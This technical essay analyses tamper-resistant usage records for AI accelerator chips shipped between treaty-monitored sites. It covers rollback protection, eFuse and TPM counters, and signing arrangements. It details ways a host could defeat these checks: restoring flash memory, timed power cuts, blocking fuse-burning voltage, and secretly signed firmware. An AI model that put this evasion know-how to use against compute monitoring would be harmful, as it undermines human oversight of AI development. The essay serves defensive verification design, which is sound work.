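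NVIDIA's automotive chips, like Android phones, can hold two copies of their start-up software. When the chip raises its minimum version number, it uses the lower of the two copies' versions so that both remain usable. If one copy is version 4 and the spare is version 3, the minimum cannot rise above 3. On an AI chip with this rule, a host could keep version 3 usable by never updating the spare copy.

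Raising the minimum too far is also a risk. If an attacker set m higher than the newest release, the chip would refuse all existing firmware. NVIDIA's start-up software guards against this "malicious over-ratcheting" by blocking further changes to the fuses before it hands over to the main operating system, provided that the chip's security mode is on. A manufacturer may also hold back from raising the minimum because it wants to support tests of past releases with older firmware. *Verified boot*, documentation from Copperhead, a company that makes a hardened version of Android, mentions that rollback protection prevents such tests. The fuses also limit how many times the minimum can be raised. The configuration file on a Jetson allows 128 increases.

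Most of these worries are about raising m too soon. The operator at site A could run version 4 for a few weeks while keeping version 3 as the spare copy, then update the spare and raise m shortly before the chips leave. If version 4 failed in transit, the chip might be useless until someone installed version 5, but nobody is supposed to be using it then.

Owners may need some pressure to raise the minimum version number, m. For his own scheme, Petrie suggests that manufacturers set the new minimum in the factory on new chips and, for chips already sold, make the update a condition of keeping the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

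### Why the attestation has to include the minimum

A chip that stayed in its crate and a chip that ran version 3 for 15 days will both truthfully report version 4 at site B. The verifier can tell them apart only by knowing m, the minimum version number. If m was already 4 when the chips left site A, version 3 could not have started in transit. If m was 3, version 3 could have started, and the record of 8,000 hours proves very little.

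Petrie therefore wants the attestation to include the value of m, in a new field if necessary. For a chip in transit from site A to site B, the verifier needs this value at departure. Because m cannot go down, a genuine reading of 4 at site A rules out version 3 for the whole journey. If the verifier checked m only at site B, a host who left with m = 3 could run version 3, reinstall version 4 and then raise m to 4 just before arriving, and the verifier would still read 4.

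Some existing attestations come closer to this than others. An Android phone's attestation can include a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the signed descriptions of its system software. Android's documentation suggests comparing the digest with a list of known good releases. This identifies the software on the phone now, but not what was on it last week. AMD's SEV-SNP reports are more useful. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft internet standard for describing these reports, has separate entries for the installed and committed firmware versions. The committed version serves roughly the same purpose as m.

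The verifier also has to know where each field comes from. The Linux kernel documentation describes another command that lets the operator set the firmware version in the attestation report. There may be sound operational reasons for this, but a verifier should not treat a value the host can choose as if the hardware had supplied it. NVIDIA's automotive start-up software also leaves a message for the operating system, with no mention of a signature, recording whether it raised the minimum firmware version, failed to, or skipped the step because nobody had burned the opt-in fuse. The owner may find this message helpful, but a host could alter it before showing it to anyone.

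### When the problem is a new release

A minimum version number keeps out old firmware, but it does not help if a newer release fails to count use. In 2021, NVIDIA accidentally undid one of its own restrictions with a newer release. It had limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but that March it published a test driver containing internal development code that removed the limit on one model, the GeForce RTX 3060, in some configurations. NVIDIA admitted the mistake and withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep their copies. A rule against old versions would not have blocked the driver, because it was genuine and newer than the ones that enforced the limit.

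Suppose the accelerator manufacturer made a similar mistake in version 5. It could publish a corrected version 6, but the host decides what to install and would have no reason to install it. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips they last updated before that release came out. He recommends thorough testing before release and, when a flaw gets through, a new version with a higher minimum. If somebody notices the flaw in time, the verifier could insist on m = 6 before the chips leave.

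Firmware deliberately designed not to count use would be harder to deal with, because whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can make it pass every check. Petrie considers that someone might steal the key, or that an employee of the manufacturer might add a backdoor or create a modified version. A government might also order the manufacturer to sign such firmware.

The signer would give the secret release the same version number as the existing one, version 4. The chip would accept both files, and the host could switch between them without leaving a trace in m, the chip's minimum version number. If the secret release were version 5 instead, starting it would raise m to 5. The chip could then no longer go back to version 4, and the verifier would notice.

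### Who should sign, if the manufacturer is on one side?

This matters a great deal for a treaty because the chipmaker is under some country's jurisdiction. Suppose that country is X and its rival in the agreement is Y.

If the convoy belongs to an operator in X and the inspectors come from Y, X could have its own manufacturer secretly sign a firmware release, which rollback protection would not prevent. If the operator is in Y and the inspectors come from X, the record is more convincing, since the operator probably cannot get anything signed. But Y then has to worry that X could have the manufacturer sign an update that disables Y's chips, spies on their work or adds hours of use to the record that never happened.

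One defence is to require more than one signature. Petrie suggests this for his licences, which would have to be signed by several regulators, or perhaps by two-thirds of an approved group. If firmware worked the same way, the chip would start a release only if both X and Y had signed it, so neither could introduce a secret version alone. However, either could block an update, including an urgent security fix.

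The bigger obstacle is that the root of trust has to check for the second signature. AMD could not update that part of its Naples processors, and other chips now in use may have the same limitation. Threshold signing partly solves this problem. Two parties hold shares of one key and can only sign together, but the result looks like any other signature, so the chip needs no new code. This works only if nobody has ever held the complete key, and manufacturers have held the complete keys for existing chips. Those chips would have to switch to a new, jointly created key, if their hardware allows it.

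Another answer is a public log where the manufacturer must enter a fingerprint of every release and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Part of this exists for Google's Pixel phones. Android's documentation describes a tool that downloads an official release, verifies it and calculates the digest that should appear in an attestation. The verifier at site B could do the same for version 4. However, a secret release that ran only while the chip was in transit would never appear in an attestation, so the verifier would have nothing to look up. The log could stop such a release only if the chip refused firmware without proof of a log entry, and whoever issued those proofs would in effect be a second signer.

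The manufacturer could also publish its source code for review. AMD published the source of the SEV-SNP firmware for its Genoa processors in August 2023, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024). Engineers from Y could read the code and confirm that it counts properly. They would also need to compile it themselves and check that the result exactly matches the file the manufacturer signed, since the published code could otherwise differ from the code on the chip.

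Review may not catch every flaw in the firmware. Buhren and colleagues cite the many flaws researchers have found in comparable security processors, and conclude that designers should plan for firmware bugs. Petrie recommends review and attempted attacks by people with no ties to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer may prioritise low cost and little disruption to customers. However, even a perfect review of version 4 would not reveal a second, secret version of the firmware that is also numbered 4.

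Joint signing is the only one of these measures that stops a secret release while the chips are out of sight, because the chip enforces it without an inspector. But it is of little use without review, because Y would be signing files it did not understand. If the chips accept the manufacturer's signature alone, Y would probably have to rely on measures outside the chip, such as seals on the crates or its own inspectors in the convoy.

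X would still risk exposure, because the secret release has to reach the people who install it on 1,000 chips, and any of them could keep a copy and pass it to Y. Y could then check the manufacturer's signature and show other countries that the release is genuine and does not count chip use.

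## How does a counter that cannot go down work, and how much use can it record?

A minimum firmware version stops the host from running releases that do not count use, but the host can still restore an old copy of the usage record. The chip needs a monotonic counter to detect this, and the simplest kind is a row of eFuses.

The chip burns one more of these bits for each count, so the value of the counter is the number of burnt bits. A row of eight bits shows three as 11100000 and four as 11110000. Ordinary binary would not work, because counting from 3 to 4 means changing 011 to 100, and burnt bits cannot return to 0. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call the one-bit-per-count method unary counting. They think it is probably practical only for events that are rare and unlikely to reach a high total, such as licence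 activations.

A row of n bits allows at most n increases, however the count is encoded, because every increase has to burn at least one intact bit.

Some fuses will be faulty, so the designer adds spares, and if a bit does not burn, the chip can burn the next one. A bit that already reads 1 when the chip leaves the factory does little harm, because the verifier compares the readings at departure and arrival, and the extra 1 is in both. A host who found a way to burn more bits would only make the chip look more heavily used.

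### Protecting a large record with a small counter

The full usage record may be far too large for eFuses, but the chip can keep it in ordinary flash memory if it ties the record to the counter. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, describe this method for cloud programs. Whenever a program saves its data, it raises the counter and saves the new value with the data. After a restart, it compares the saved value with the counter. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, explain that the program computes a digest of everything it has stored, joins the counter value to it, and signs the result.

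Suppose one of the 1,000 accelerators works this way and saves its record once a day while it runs. It leaves site A with 40 burnt bits.

1. The host copies the flash memory. The record in it reads 8,000 hours and carries the counter value 40.
2. During the 15-day run, the chip burns a bit and saves a new record each day. The last one reads 8,360 hours and carries the value 55.
3. The host switches the chip off and restores the old copy.
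4. At site B the chip finds a valid signature on the record, but the record carries the value 40 and the chip has 55 burnt bits. It rejects the record.

The host cannot change 40 to 55 in the old record without invalidating the signature, and it cannot repair 15 fuses. (A power failure between burning the bit and saving the record would also leave the two out of step, which is a separate problem.)

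A mismatch does not always mean fraud. Burke and colleagues point out that cloud administrators often have good reasons to restore an earlier state, for example when a new release crashes. Their system allows this if a policy authorises it, and records each case in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An engineer who repaired a chip's damaged memory from a backup would cause the same mismatch as the host in the example. For a 20-day shipment, the parties could agree that nobody restores anything on the way.

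Each of these counters normally belongs to a single machine. Brandenburger and colleagues consider this their main disadvantage, because cloud programs need to move between machines. For a usage record it is an advantage, because the verifier wants the history of one particular chip.

### Why the chip must burn the bit before it runs

The counter protects only what the chip saved up to the counter's last increase. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) faced this limit in *CRISP*, when they built rollback protection for cloud programs. Raising the counter at every disk write was slow, so they grouped writes into batches and raised it once per batch. An attacker can therefore roll back the writes within a batch. Their batches each cover a short, fixed period, but on a chip with a few hundred eFuses, each bit would have to cover hours or days.

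Suppose the chip burns one bit after every 24 hours of running and keeps its running total in flash memory between burns. The host copies the flash memory, runs the chip for 23 hours, switches it off and restores the copy. This erases the 23 hours from the record, and the restored record still matches the counter because the chip never reached the 24 hours needed to burn a bit. Sixteen such sessions cover the whole 360-hour run, and the chip arrives at site B with 8,000 hours on its record and the same number of burnt bits as at site A.

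To prevent this, the chip must burn the bit first. Each burned bit then allows up to 24 hours of running, after which the chip must burn another to continue. If the chip loses power after 23 hours, it loses the remaining hour. It could keep that hour only by recording it in flash memory, and the host could restore that record repeatedly to reuse the same hour.

| What the host does | Bits burnt if the chip burns one after each 24 hours | Bits burnt if the chip burns one before each 24 hours |
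|---|---|---|
| Runs for 15 days without a break | 15 | 15 |
| Runs 16 sessions of up to 23 hours, restoring the memory after each | 0 | 16 |
| Starts the chip for five minutes | 0 | 1 |

Other designs also record use before it happens. In Petrie's scheme, a chip records a licence as used before it starts work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could round its stored count up by a certain amount each time it starts.

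The drawback is that the counter can record more time than honest users actually used. A five-minute test sets one bit, just as a full day does, so a verifier who sees one new bit knows only that the chip ran for some time, up to 24 hours.

### How long a few hundred bits last

Manufacturers publish little about eFuse memory, so Petrie can only guess that existing AI chips have tens or perhaps hundreds of unused bits. The table gives the number of bits a chip would need for five years. Every row after the first assumes that the chip runs continuously.

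| What one bit stands for | Bits needed for five years |
|---|---|
| One power-up, at one restart a week | 260 |
| 10^15 clock cycles, or about 7.7 days (Petrie's example licence) | 237 |
| 24 hours of running | 1,825 |
| One hour of running | 43,800 |
| One minute of running | 2,628,000 |

Petrie's range therefore allows for weekly restarts, but only towards its upper end. At that rate, a chip with 100 spare bits would run out in less than two years. Daily restarts would use up 260 bits in under nine months. Restarts also increase the number of bits needed to record running time, because each one can waste part of a block. With one restart a week, a chip that burns a bit for every 24 hours could need as many as 2,085 bits instead of 1,825.

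Spreading the bits over a longer period makes them less useful. If 100 bits had to cover five years of continuous running, each would stand for 438 hours, longer than the whole hidden run. A chip that burned a bit after every 438 hours might show no change at site B even if the host never altered its memory. If the chip also burned a bit at each start, the record would at least show that someone had switched it on.

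Petrie suggests making each licence larger, so that the regulator can cope with the shortage by issuing fewer of them. A usage record could save bits by counting only during shipments. New chips could also have more eFuses, since Petrie's guess is about the space left over on chips designed with other uses in mind.

Once all the bits have burnt, the counter cannot record any more work. The designer should therefore make the chip either refuse to start or report that the counter is full, so that the verifier knows any later work would go unrecorded.

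Quantities that rise quickly, such as the number of calculations, cannot go straight into any permanent counter. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the exact count in fast working memory and copying it to flash memory perhaps once an hour, because saving takes time and frequent writes wear flash out. A small capacitor would hold enough charge to save the latest value if the power failed. The counter keeps the resolution of the working memory, but the host must not be able to restore an earlier flash copy.

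### Counters in separate components

Most larger monotonic counters are outside the main processor. Hartono and colleagues compared several, including the replay-protected memory block (RPMB) in some flash storage devices and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in many computers. They also compared the counters that Intel once offered with SGX, a feature that shields a program from the rest of the computer. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) had already measured the SGX counters. The table adds eFuses and a component in Apple's devices.

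| Counter | Where it is | How far it can count | Time per increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare eFuses | On the AI chip | Tens or hundreds (Petrie's guess) | No figure |
| RPMB | In a flash storage device | About 4.3 billion | 20 milliseconds |
| TPM | In a security component, often on the motherboard | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 milliseconds |
| Intel SGX (withdrawn) | In flash memory outside the processor | 1.05 million | 80 to 250 milliseconds |
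| Apple's Secure Storage Component | In a separate chip | 255, with resets to 0 | No figure |

These speeds are a serious problem for a busy database but not for an hour meter. Even the slowest SGX counter would delay the chip by only a quarter of a second each hour. Brandenburger and colleagues explain that TPM counters are slow partly by design, to keep anyone from running the counter up to its limit.

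Wear matters more. Matetic and colleagues found that an SGX counter became unusable after 1.05 million writes, which is about two years at one write a minute, or three days at one every 250 milliseconds. At the lower limit in the table, a TPM counter would last about seven months at one increase a minute but 34 years at one an hour. An RPMB counter could rise once a second for 136 years. (That is the highest number the RPMB can represent, and the flash memory behind it may wear out sooner.)

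Any of these components except Apple's could therefore count hours for the life of an AI chip. The harder problem is that the host can reach the wires connecting a separate component to the chip. If the host can restore the component's memory to an earlier state, or replace the component with one that holds a lower count, it can roll back the usage record regardless of the counter's capacity.

An RPMB deals with this by sharing a secret key with the processor. Each write request must include a code computed with that key and the current value of the write counter, and each accepted write raises the counter. If the host records a request and sends it again later, the flash device rejects it because its code was computed with an old counter value. Hartono and colleagues assume that a trusted party installs the key, which also makes a replacement device detectable because it would have the wrong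 key. An AI chip that used an RPMB would also need a trusted party to install the key in the factory, because a host that was present could keep a copy and use it to authorise any write.

The SGX counters were less secure. Matetic and colleagues noted that they were stored in a passive flash chip shared with the computer's start-up firmware. Removing the motherboard battery or reinstalling Intel's supporting software deleted all the counters. Because a counter could be deleted without being lowered, a verifier should treat a missing counter as a failed check and never as a new counter.

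Intel later removed these counters from every type of computer. Its support staff explained on the company's forum that the counters depended on a management component that almost no servers have, and most SGX customers used servers. The staff confirmed that the removal was a business decision, not a response to a security problem. Burke and colleagues add that the newer equivalents, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, also lack trusted counters, so they need a TPM or some other source.

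Matetic and colleagues' solution spreads the counter over several computers. Whenever a program saves its data, the other machines record the new value, and after a restart the program retrieves it from them. On a local network this took only one to two milliseconds and did not wear out any memory. The 1,000 accelerators in the convoy could in principle store each other's counter values in this way. But the scheme has a known weakness to a reset of the whole group at once. The host controls all 1,000 chips, so it could switch them off together and restore every memory to the same earlier moment.

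### Apple's counter for passcode attempts

The iPhone 5c kept its count of wrong passcodes in flash memory, which is why Skorobogatov could restore an earlier count. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how newer devices pair the Secure Enclave, a protected subsystem within the main chip, with a separate Secure Storage Component. This component has its own key, unchangeable start-up code and sensors that detect physical tampering. The two communicate over dedicated wires with an encrypted and authenticated protocol. In devices first released since autumn 2020, the component also counts passcode attempts. The January 2026 edition of Apple's security guide still describes the same design.

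When someone enters a passcode, the component goes through these steps:

1. It raises the counter by one.
2. If the counter now exceeds the maximum, such as 10 attempts, it erases the data needed to unlock the phone.
3. Otherwise, it checks the passcode.
4. If the passcode is correct, it releases the data and sets the counter back to 0.

The counter rises before the guess is checked, so a wrong guess still counts even if someone cuts the power afterwards. Burning a bit before allowing use follows the same order. The component enforces the limit, so restoring the phone's ordinary flash memory does not change the count.

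Apple's counter would not work as a usage record because it returns to 0 with every correct passcode and has only eight bits. An AI chip would need a version with more bits and no reset, but it could use the same arrangement of a separate component, a private connection and shared keys. Apple's older devices had a weaker design, in which the storage was also connected only to the Secure Enclave but was a simple memory chip with no security features of its own. A host who cut into those wires could tamper with the memory with little difficulty, whereas the newer component checks that it is communicating with the right chip.

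### The restart count in a TPM's attestation

TPMs already produce something close to a signed usage record. According to Debian's *tpm2_gettime(1)*, a manual page for a TPM command, a TPM 2.0 can sign a statement that contains four values:

- *time*: milliseconds since the TPM last started;
- *clock*: milliseconds for which the TPM has had power;
- *reset count*: the number of TPM resets, which normally accompany a full restart of the computer;
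- *restart count*: the number of certain lesser interruptions, such as an orderly shutdown of the TPM, since the last reset.

An inspector could compare the reset count at departure and arrival to learn whether the computer had started in between, and use the clock to estimate how long it had run.

These values can return to zero. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)* defines both the clock and the reset count as totals since the last TPM2_Clear, a command that wipes the owner's settings from the TPM. The restart count returns to zero at each reset. If the host is allowed to clear the TPM, the verifier cannot rely on the reset count as a monotonic counter. For example, if the count was 40 at site A, the host could clear the TPM after the hidden run and reboot the computer about 40 times to bring the count back to the expected value.

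A designer could make a reset detectable by having the command that clears the counter also destroy the key that signs the attestation. The host could still reset the count, but it could no longer produce an attestation with the signature the verifier expects. The safer choice for an AI chip is a counter that no command can clear, not even one from the owner or a repair shop.

A TPM's reset count is also the wrong measure, because the TPM belongs to the surrounding computer and counts how often that computer started, not how often the accelerator did. The host could move the accelerators to other computers for 15 days and then put them back, and the original TPMs would not record their use elsewhere.

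### Timers for exposing recycled chips

The electronics trade has a similar problem with dealers who sell used chips as new. *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs* (Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2014) explains that a recycled chip has the same functions and packaging as an unused one, which makes the two very hard to tell apart. Researchers have therefore designed usage timers to be built into the chip.

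One type of timer uses antifuses, which are gaps in a circuit that a burst of voltage turns into permanent connections. It works like the eFuse counter, but with a clock added. Each time the chip has run for a set interval, the timer programs one more antifuse, so the number of programmed antifuses gives the total running time.

The interval can be short, but *Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor and Robust and High-Quality PUFs for Counterfeit IC Detection* (2015) notes that the size of the antifuse memory limits accuracy. The University of California's *Innovative Sensors for Detection of Counterfeited ICs* likewise says that antifuse timers need a large area on the chip to give more precise readings. Both sources promote rival sensors and so have a reason to stress this drawback, but their claim is consistent with the arithmetic, since an antifuse timer needs as many cells as an eFuse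 counter needs bits.

Other sensors measure wear. Transistors slow down slightly with use, and comparing a small test circuit on the chip with a new one can reveal this. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that sensors based on ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch back and forth at a measurable speed, identify recycled chips with more than 99 per cent accuracy within a month of moderate use. The 2015 proposal uses a different circuit that exaggerates ageing, and its analysis suggests that this circuit could detect a few seconds of use.

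Wear is attractive to a verifier because it is not data, so the host cannot copy it and write it back. But these sensors separate used chips from new ones, and the verifier at site B has the harder task of distinguishing a chip with 8,000 hours of wear from one with 8,360. The published accuracy figures do not show that the sensors can do this.

The antifuse timers were also designed for a different opponent, the dealer in recycled chips. The dealer gets chips that someone else has used for years. That earlier user had no reason to interfere with the timer, but the host of an AI chip does. If a timer keeps its partial count in working memory and programs a cell only at the end of each interval, the host can keep it from ever programming one by repeatedly switching the chip off just before the interval ends. The host would not need to restore any memory to do this. A timer for AI chips would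 need to program the cell at the start of the interval.

*Silicon Dating* reported no known product that included any of this ageing-detection hardware in 2020. The idea of a built-in, irreversible usage timer is therefore well established in research but lacks the years of commercial use that might have exposed its weaknesses.

### Coarse or fine counting

A count of power-ups is very useful to a verifier who expects no use at all. If the permanent start-up code burns a bit at each power-up, one additional burnt bit shows that someone started the chip, even with older firmware. Before leaving, the inspectors would only have to make sure that the chips had no power, since a chip that stayed on could keep working without a new power-up.

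A power-up count does not measure how much the chip computed, so the host could pass off the whole 15-day run as a brief test. To limit this, the chip could burn another bit before each further 24 hours of operation. One new bit per chip would then allow at most a day's work, about a twelfth of what the shipment would need to reach the draft treaty's prohibited level. The designer could tighten this limit by making the first bit after each start allow only ten minutes. A short test would then burn one bit, anything longer at least two, and the 15-day run 16. A chip in everyday use would need many more bits. If it ran continuously with a weekly restart, it would burn eight bits a week, or 2,080 in five years.

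A count of hours still does not show what the chip did in that time, so it is sometimes better to count the event that matters. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that supplied machine-learning software and wanted to limit how many models a customer produced with it. The customer could get round the limit by returning the software to an earlier state. A counter that rose once per model would have been enough, because the company did not need to know how many hours each model took.

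A shipment is similar, because any use at all matters. A designer with only 100 spare bits would do better to use them to count power-ups than to record years of running time. Finer counting is worthwhile if the parties expect legitimate use during shipment, or if they want the same record to cover the chip's working life at the declared sites. It would probably require a separate counter component, and the record's security would then depend on the connection between that component and the chip.

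## What if the counter's write is interrupted or blocked?

A chip that ties its usage record to a monotonic counter has to make two separate writes. It burns a bit in the counter, and it saves the record with the counter's new value in flash memory. The host controls the chip's power and can cut it between the two writes. An ordinary power failure could also interrupt the chip at that point.

Suppose one of the 1,000 accelerators has 40 burnt bits and a record with the value 40. It must now update both to record another day of use. If the power fails between the two writes, the result depends on which came first.

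| Order of writes | State after a power cut between them | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Counter, then record | 41 burnt bits, record carries 40 | The chip rejects its own record, although nobody has restored anything |
| Record, then counter | 40 burnt bits, record carries 41 | The host can put back the old record, which still matches the counter, and repeat the day without its being counted |

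Brandenburger and colleagues warn that if a program advances the counter but crashes before saving its new state, it might falsely report a rollback by an honest host, because it cannot distinguish a crash from a restored copy. The program may also be permanently stuck. Parno, Lorch and colleagues explained in *Memoir* (2011) that the counter will always be at least one ahead of every saved state the computer can offer, so the program will reject them all.

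If the chip writes the record before burning the bit, it can recover from an interruption by burning the missing bit at its next start, but a dishonest host can prevent that by restoring the old record before the restart. If the chip has already done the day's work, that day goes unrecorded, as it also would on a chip that burns its bit only after each 24 hours. If no work can start until both writes are complete, the host gains no running time however often it repeats the attack.

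### Redoing the interrupted step

*Memoir* lets a program redo the step that a crash interrupted, and no other. Its protected memory holds a fingerprint of every request the program has received, in place of a simple count. If rₙ is the nth request, the fingerprint Hₙ is:

- H₀ = 0
- Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

‖ means that the program joins the two values before computing the hash, a short number that changes if any part of the input changes. Before each step, the computer saves the latest state and the next request to disk. After a crash, it returns both to the program, which checks that they produce the hash stored in protected memory. If they do, the program redoes the request.

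Repeating the request is safe only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same state and request always give the same result. An attacker then learns nothing new from the repetition, and the check fails if the attacker substitutes a different request.

The program updates the fingerprint before it starts processing the request. Parno and colleagues give the example of a password checker that takes longer to respond to wrong guesses. An attacker could submit a guess, wait until a correct one would have produced an answer, and then cut the power. If the fingerprint had not yet changed, the wrong guess would not count.

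The main drawback is that repeated writes wear out the memory. *Memoir* uses the protected memory in a TPM, which Parno and colleagues expected to survive about 100,000 writes. At one write a second it would last less than 28 hours, and at one an hour about 11 years. A faster version of *Memoir* writes to this memory only twice each time the computer starts, but it needs a backup power supply to give it time to save the fingerprint before the power goes out. If an attacker unplugs the backup supply, the program detects this at the next start and will not continue. This prevents a rollback, but a real power failure without a backup supply would also lock out an honest user.

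An AI chip could not keep such a fingerprint in eFuses, because a new fingerprint changes some bits from 1 to 0. It would need rewritable memory that the host cannot reach.

Strackx and Piessens (2016), in *Ariadne*, reduced the wear to the theoretical minimum of one changed bit per update. They set three requirements:

1. An attacker cannot pass off an old state as a current one.
2. Once a program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances.
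3. A sudden loss of power never leaves the program permanently stuck.

A row of eFuses also changes one bit per update, but recovery after a crash takes more than one. Burke and colleagues use Ariadne's recovery rule in their own system, which raises the counter by two after every crash. Without this rule, an attacker could let the program prepare a new state for the value 41, cut the power before the counter rises from 40, and repeat this with different inputs. The attacker would then have several valid states for 41 and could choose the most convenient one. Raising the counter from 40 to 42 makes all of those states invalid.

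On a chip with 100 spare eFuses, 50 such recoveries would use up the counter. Some crashes may also leave the storage with several possible states, or no valid one, and Burke and colleagues leave the choice to the system's administrators. For a chip in transit, the only administrators are the host's own staff, the people a verifier would least want making that choice.

### Treating every mismatch as an attack

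PALÆMON, the service that Gregor and colleagues built to manage passwords and keys for cloud programs, makes no attempt to recover. It follows three steps:

1. At start-up, it compares a version number in its database with a hardware counter and exits if they differ.
2. It raises the counter, checks that the counter is now exactly one ahead of the database, and only then accepts requests.
3. At an orderly shutdown, it finishes its work and raises the version number in the database, so that the two match again.

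The two numbers differ for as long as the service is running, so the service cannot restart after a crash. Gregor and colleagues explicitly treat a crash as an attack. This is workable because they assume well-maintained machines with backup power and a second copy of the service that can take over. The advantage is that the counter rises only once per session, however many changes the service makes to its database.

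For a usage record, this rule is closer to what the verifier needs than *Memoir* or *Ariadne*, which do extra work so that an innocent user never loses data. If an AI chip's record fails to match its counter, the owner loses very little, because the burnt bits still show how many blocks of running time the chip has started. After a false alarm, somebody has to inspect the chip.

PALÆMON's rule needs two changes, though. The chip should report a mismatch and keep working, since an owner would not accept an expensive accelerator that won't start after every power failure. It should also save the record immediately after burning the bit, without waiting for an orderly shutdown. A power failure then causes a mismatch only if it falls in the short gap between the two writes.

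If a chip keeps working after a mismatch, the verifier must still be able to detect that the mismatch occurred. Suppose the host restores the old record after the 15-day run, and the chip detects the mismatch but then saves a new record with the current counter value. The record and counter now agree, but the record still omits the 360 hours. The chip should therefore report the number of burnt bits separately, so the verifier can see that it has risen from 40 to at least 55.

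PALÆMON also has a stricter setting for the programs it manages. If a program did not shut down properly, it can restart only after a board of the interested parties approves a change to its security policy. Similarly, a chip could keep reporting the mismatch until the verifier authorises a new record.

A chip that keeps its whole usage record in eFuses avoids the ordering problem, because each update takes only one write. This is another advantage of using a simple count of power-ups for a short shipment.

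### How many false alarms would 1,000 chips cause?

The number depends mostly on whether anyone has a reason to switch the chips on. The table compares PALÆMON's rule, under which every sudden loss of power causes a mismatch, with a chip that saves its record straight after burning the bit. The failure rates, the tenth-of-a-second gap between the two writes and the random timing of power failures are all assumptions.

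| What the 1,000 chips do | Innocent power failures | False alarms under PALÆMON's rule | False alarms if the record follows the burn at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in their crates for 20 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run one five-minute test each, and 1 test in 200 loses power | 5 | 5 | 0.002 |
| Run for a year, burning a bit a day, with two failures per chip | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

If the chips stay in their crates, there are no writes to interrupt. If the host tests them on the way, inspectors would have five chips to inspect under PALÆMON's rule, while the other design would produce one false alarm in about 600 such shipments. Inspectors could manage either, but 2,000 false alarms a year at a working data centre would come to about 38 a week, and they would probably stop taking them seriously.

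Real failures are less random than the table assumes. A weak power supply that dips whenever the chips start will fail close to the burn much more often, and a single tripped breaker could cut off a hundred chips at once. A cluster of mismatches on one electrical circuit, with a matching entry in the building's power log, would support an innocent explanation.

The burnt bits also help to distinguish the cases. Suppose each bit allows up to 24 hours of running, and five chips lost power during their tests and restarted. Each has two new bits, so the five chips could have run for at most 240 hours in total. If the host had run the whole shipment for 15 days and restored the memories, the verifier would find 1,000 mismatches and 15 new bits on every chip, which allow up to 360,000 hours in total.

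A host could also cause mismatches deliberately by cutting the power at the right moment on days when it has nothing to hide, so that inspectors get used to them. The verifier should therefore check the number of new bits even when there is a plausible explanation for a mismatch.

### Half-written bits in transit tickets

The calculations above assume that a write either completes or changes nothing. But a power cut during a write can leave a bit partly written, so that it sometimes reads as 1 and sometimes as 0.

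In May 2021 the security company Quarkslab published a way to use such weak bits to reset a one-way counter to zero in the MIFARE Ultralight EV1, a contactless ticket chip made by NXP. The chip's counters are the same kind as those in the Montreal tickets, and NXP had designed them to withstand interrupted writes.

The chip keeps two copies of each counter, each with a flag that shows whether its last write was complete, and uses the higher of the valid copies. If someone pulls the ticket away in the middle of a write, that copy's flag is invalid and the chip goes back to the other copy. The researchers found that a cut near the very end of a write could leave a valid flag next to a weak bit. When that bit read as 0, the copy appeared valid but held a much lower number. With further interrupted writes, they got the chip to store the low number in both copies.

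NXP reproduced the attack, acknowledged it as a vulnerability and listed the affected products, none of which had a Common Criteria security certificate. Among other things, it advised ticket companies to make an extra write to bring both copies up to date, and to start the count close to its maximum.

The ticket's protection had worked against accidental power loss, the problem it was meant for. Quarkslab explained in an earlier article that modern tags cope well when someone walks away from a reader too soon, because the power then fades fairly slowly. Carefully timed cuts are different, so an AI chip manufacturer that tested its counter only against ordinary power failures would learn little about how it would withstand a host who can choose when to cut the power.

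The weakness also affected chips from more than one manufacturer. In *Tears for fears, breaking an RFID counter*, Granier, Marty and Delion (2024) adapted this kind of attack to the ST25TB, a chip used in the tickets of several French transport systems, and broke a protection that experts had considered safe.

These tickets use EEPROM, a rewritable memory in which only the chip's own logic keeps the counter from going down. The results therefore apply most directly to AI chips whose counters are in flash memory or a similar component. An eFuse changes physically when it burns, so it should be much harder to reverse. But a partly burnt fuse might also give unreliable readings, which neither study tested. Quarkslab suspected that the tickets' one-time bits might have a related weakness, but thought that they would be much harder to corrupt and that an attack would probably clear only a few.

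### Blocking the burn on an Xbox 360

The host may also be able to stop the chip from burning bits at all. Burning an eFuse requires a suitable voltage, and if that voltage comes from outside the chip, someone can disconnect it.

Users could block the write on the Xbox 360, Microsoft's games console. Its processor burns eFuses during updates to stop older firmware from running, much as the Nintendo Switch does. According to Free60, a hobbyist site about the console, the voltage for burning them came through a resistor on the mainboard. People who modified their consoles had a reason to interfere with the burning, since an intact fuse left the older firmware usable. ConsoleMods' *Xbox 360:R-JTAG*, a guide to one such modification, suggests disabling the fuse-burning circuit while the console is open.

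The console also kept a second counter in flash memory and would not start if this counter did not match the fuses. According to Free60, an owner who knew the processor's key could edit the second counter, because Microsoft had not signed that part of the memory with its private key. A host who extracted an AI chip's key could similarly write a false record that matched the counter, which is another reason to report the burnt bits separately.

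Suppose the host of the 1,000 accelerators could disconnect the programming voltage on each board. During the 15-day run, each chip's 15 attempts to burn a bit all fail. The host then restores the flash memory to its state before the run. The old record's value of 40 matches the chip's 40 burnt bits, and the record no longer includes the 360 hours of use.

### A safe order for starting work

The chip can defeat this attack by checking each burn before it allows any work:

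1. Burn the next bit.
2. Read the bit back. The test should be stricter than a normal reading, so that a weak bit fails it.
3. If the bit has not burnt properly, try a spare one. If the spare fails too, refuse to run.
4. Save the record with the new counter value.
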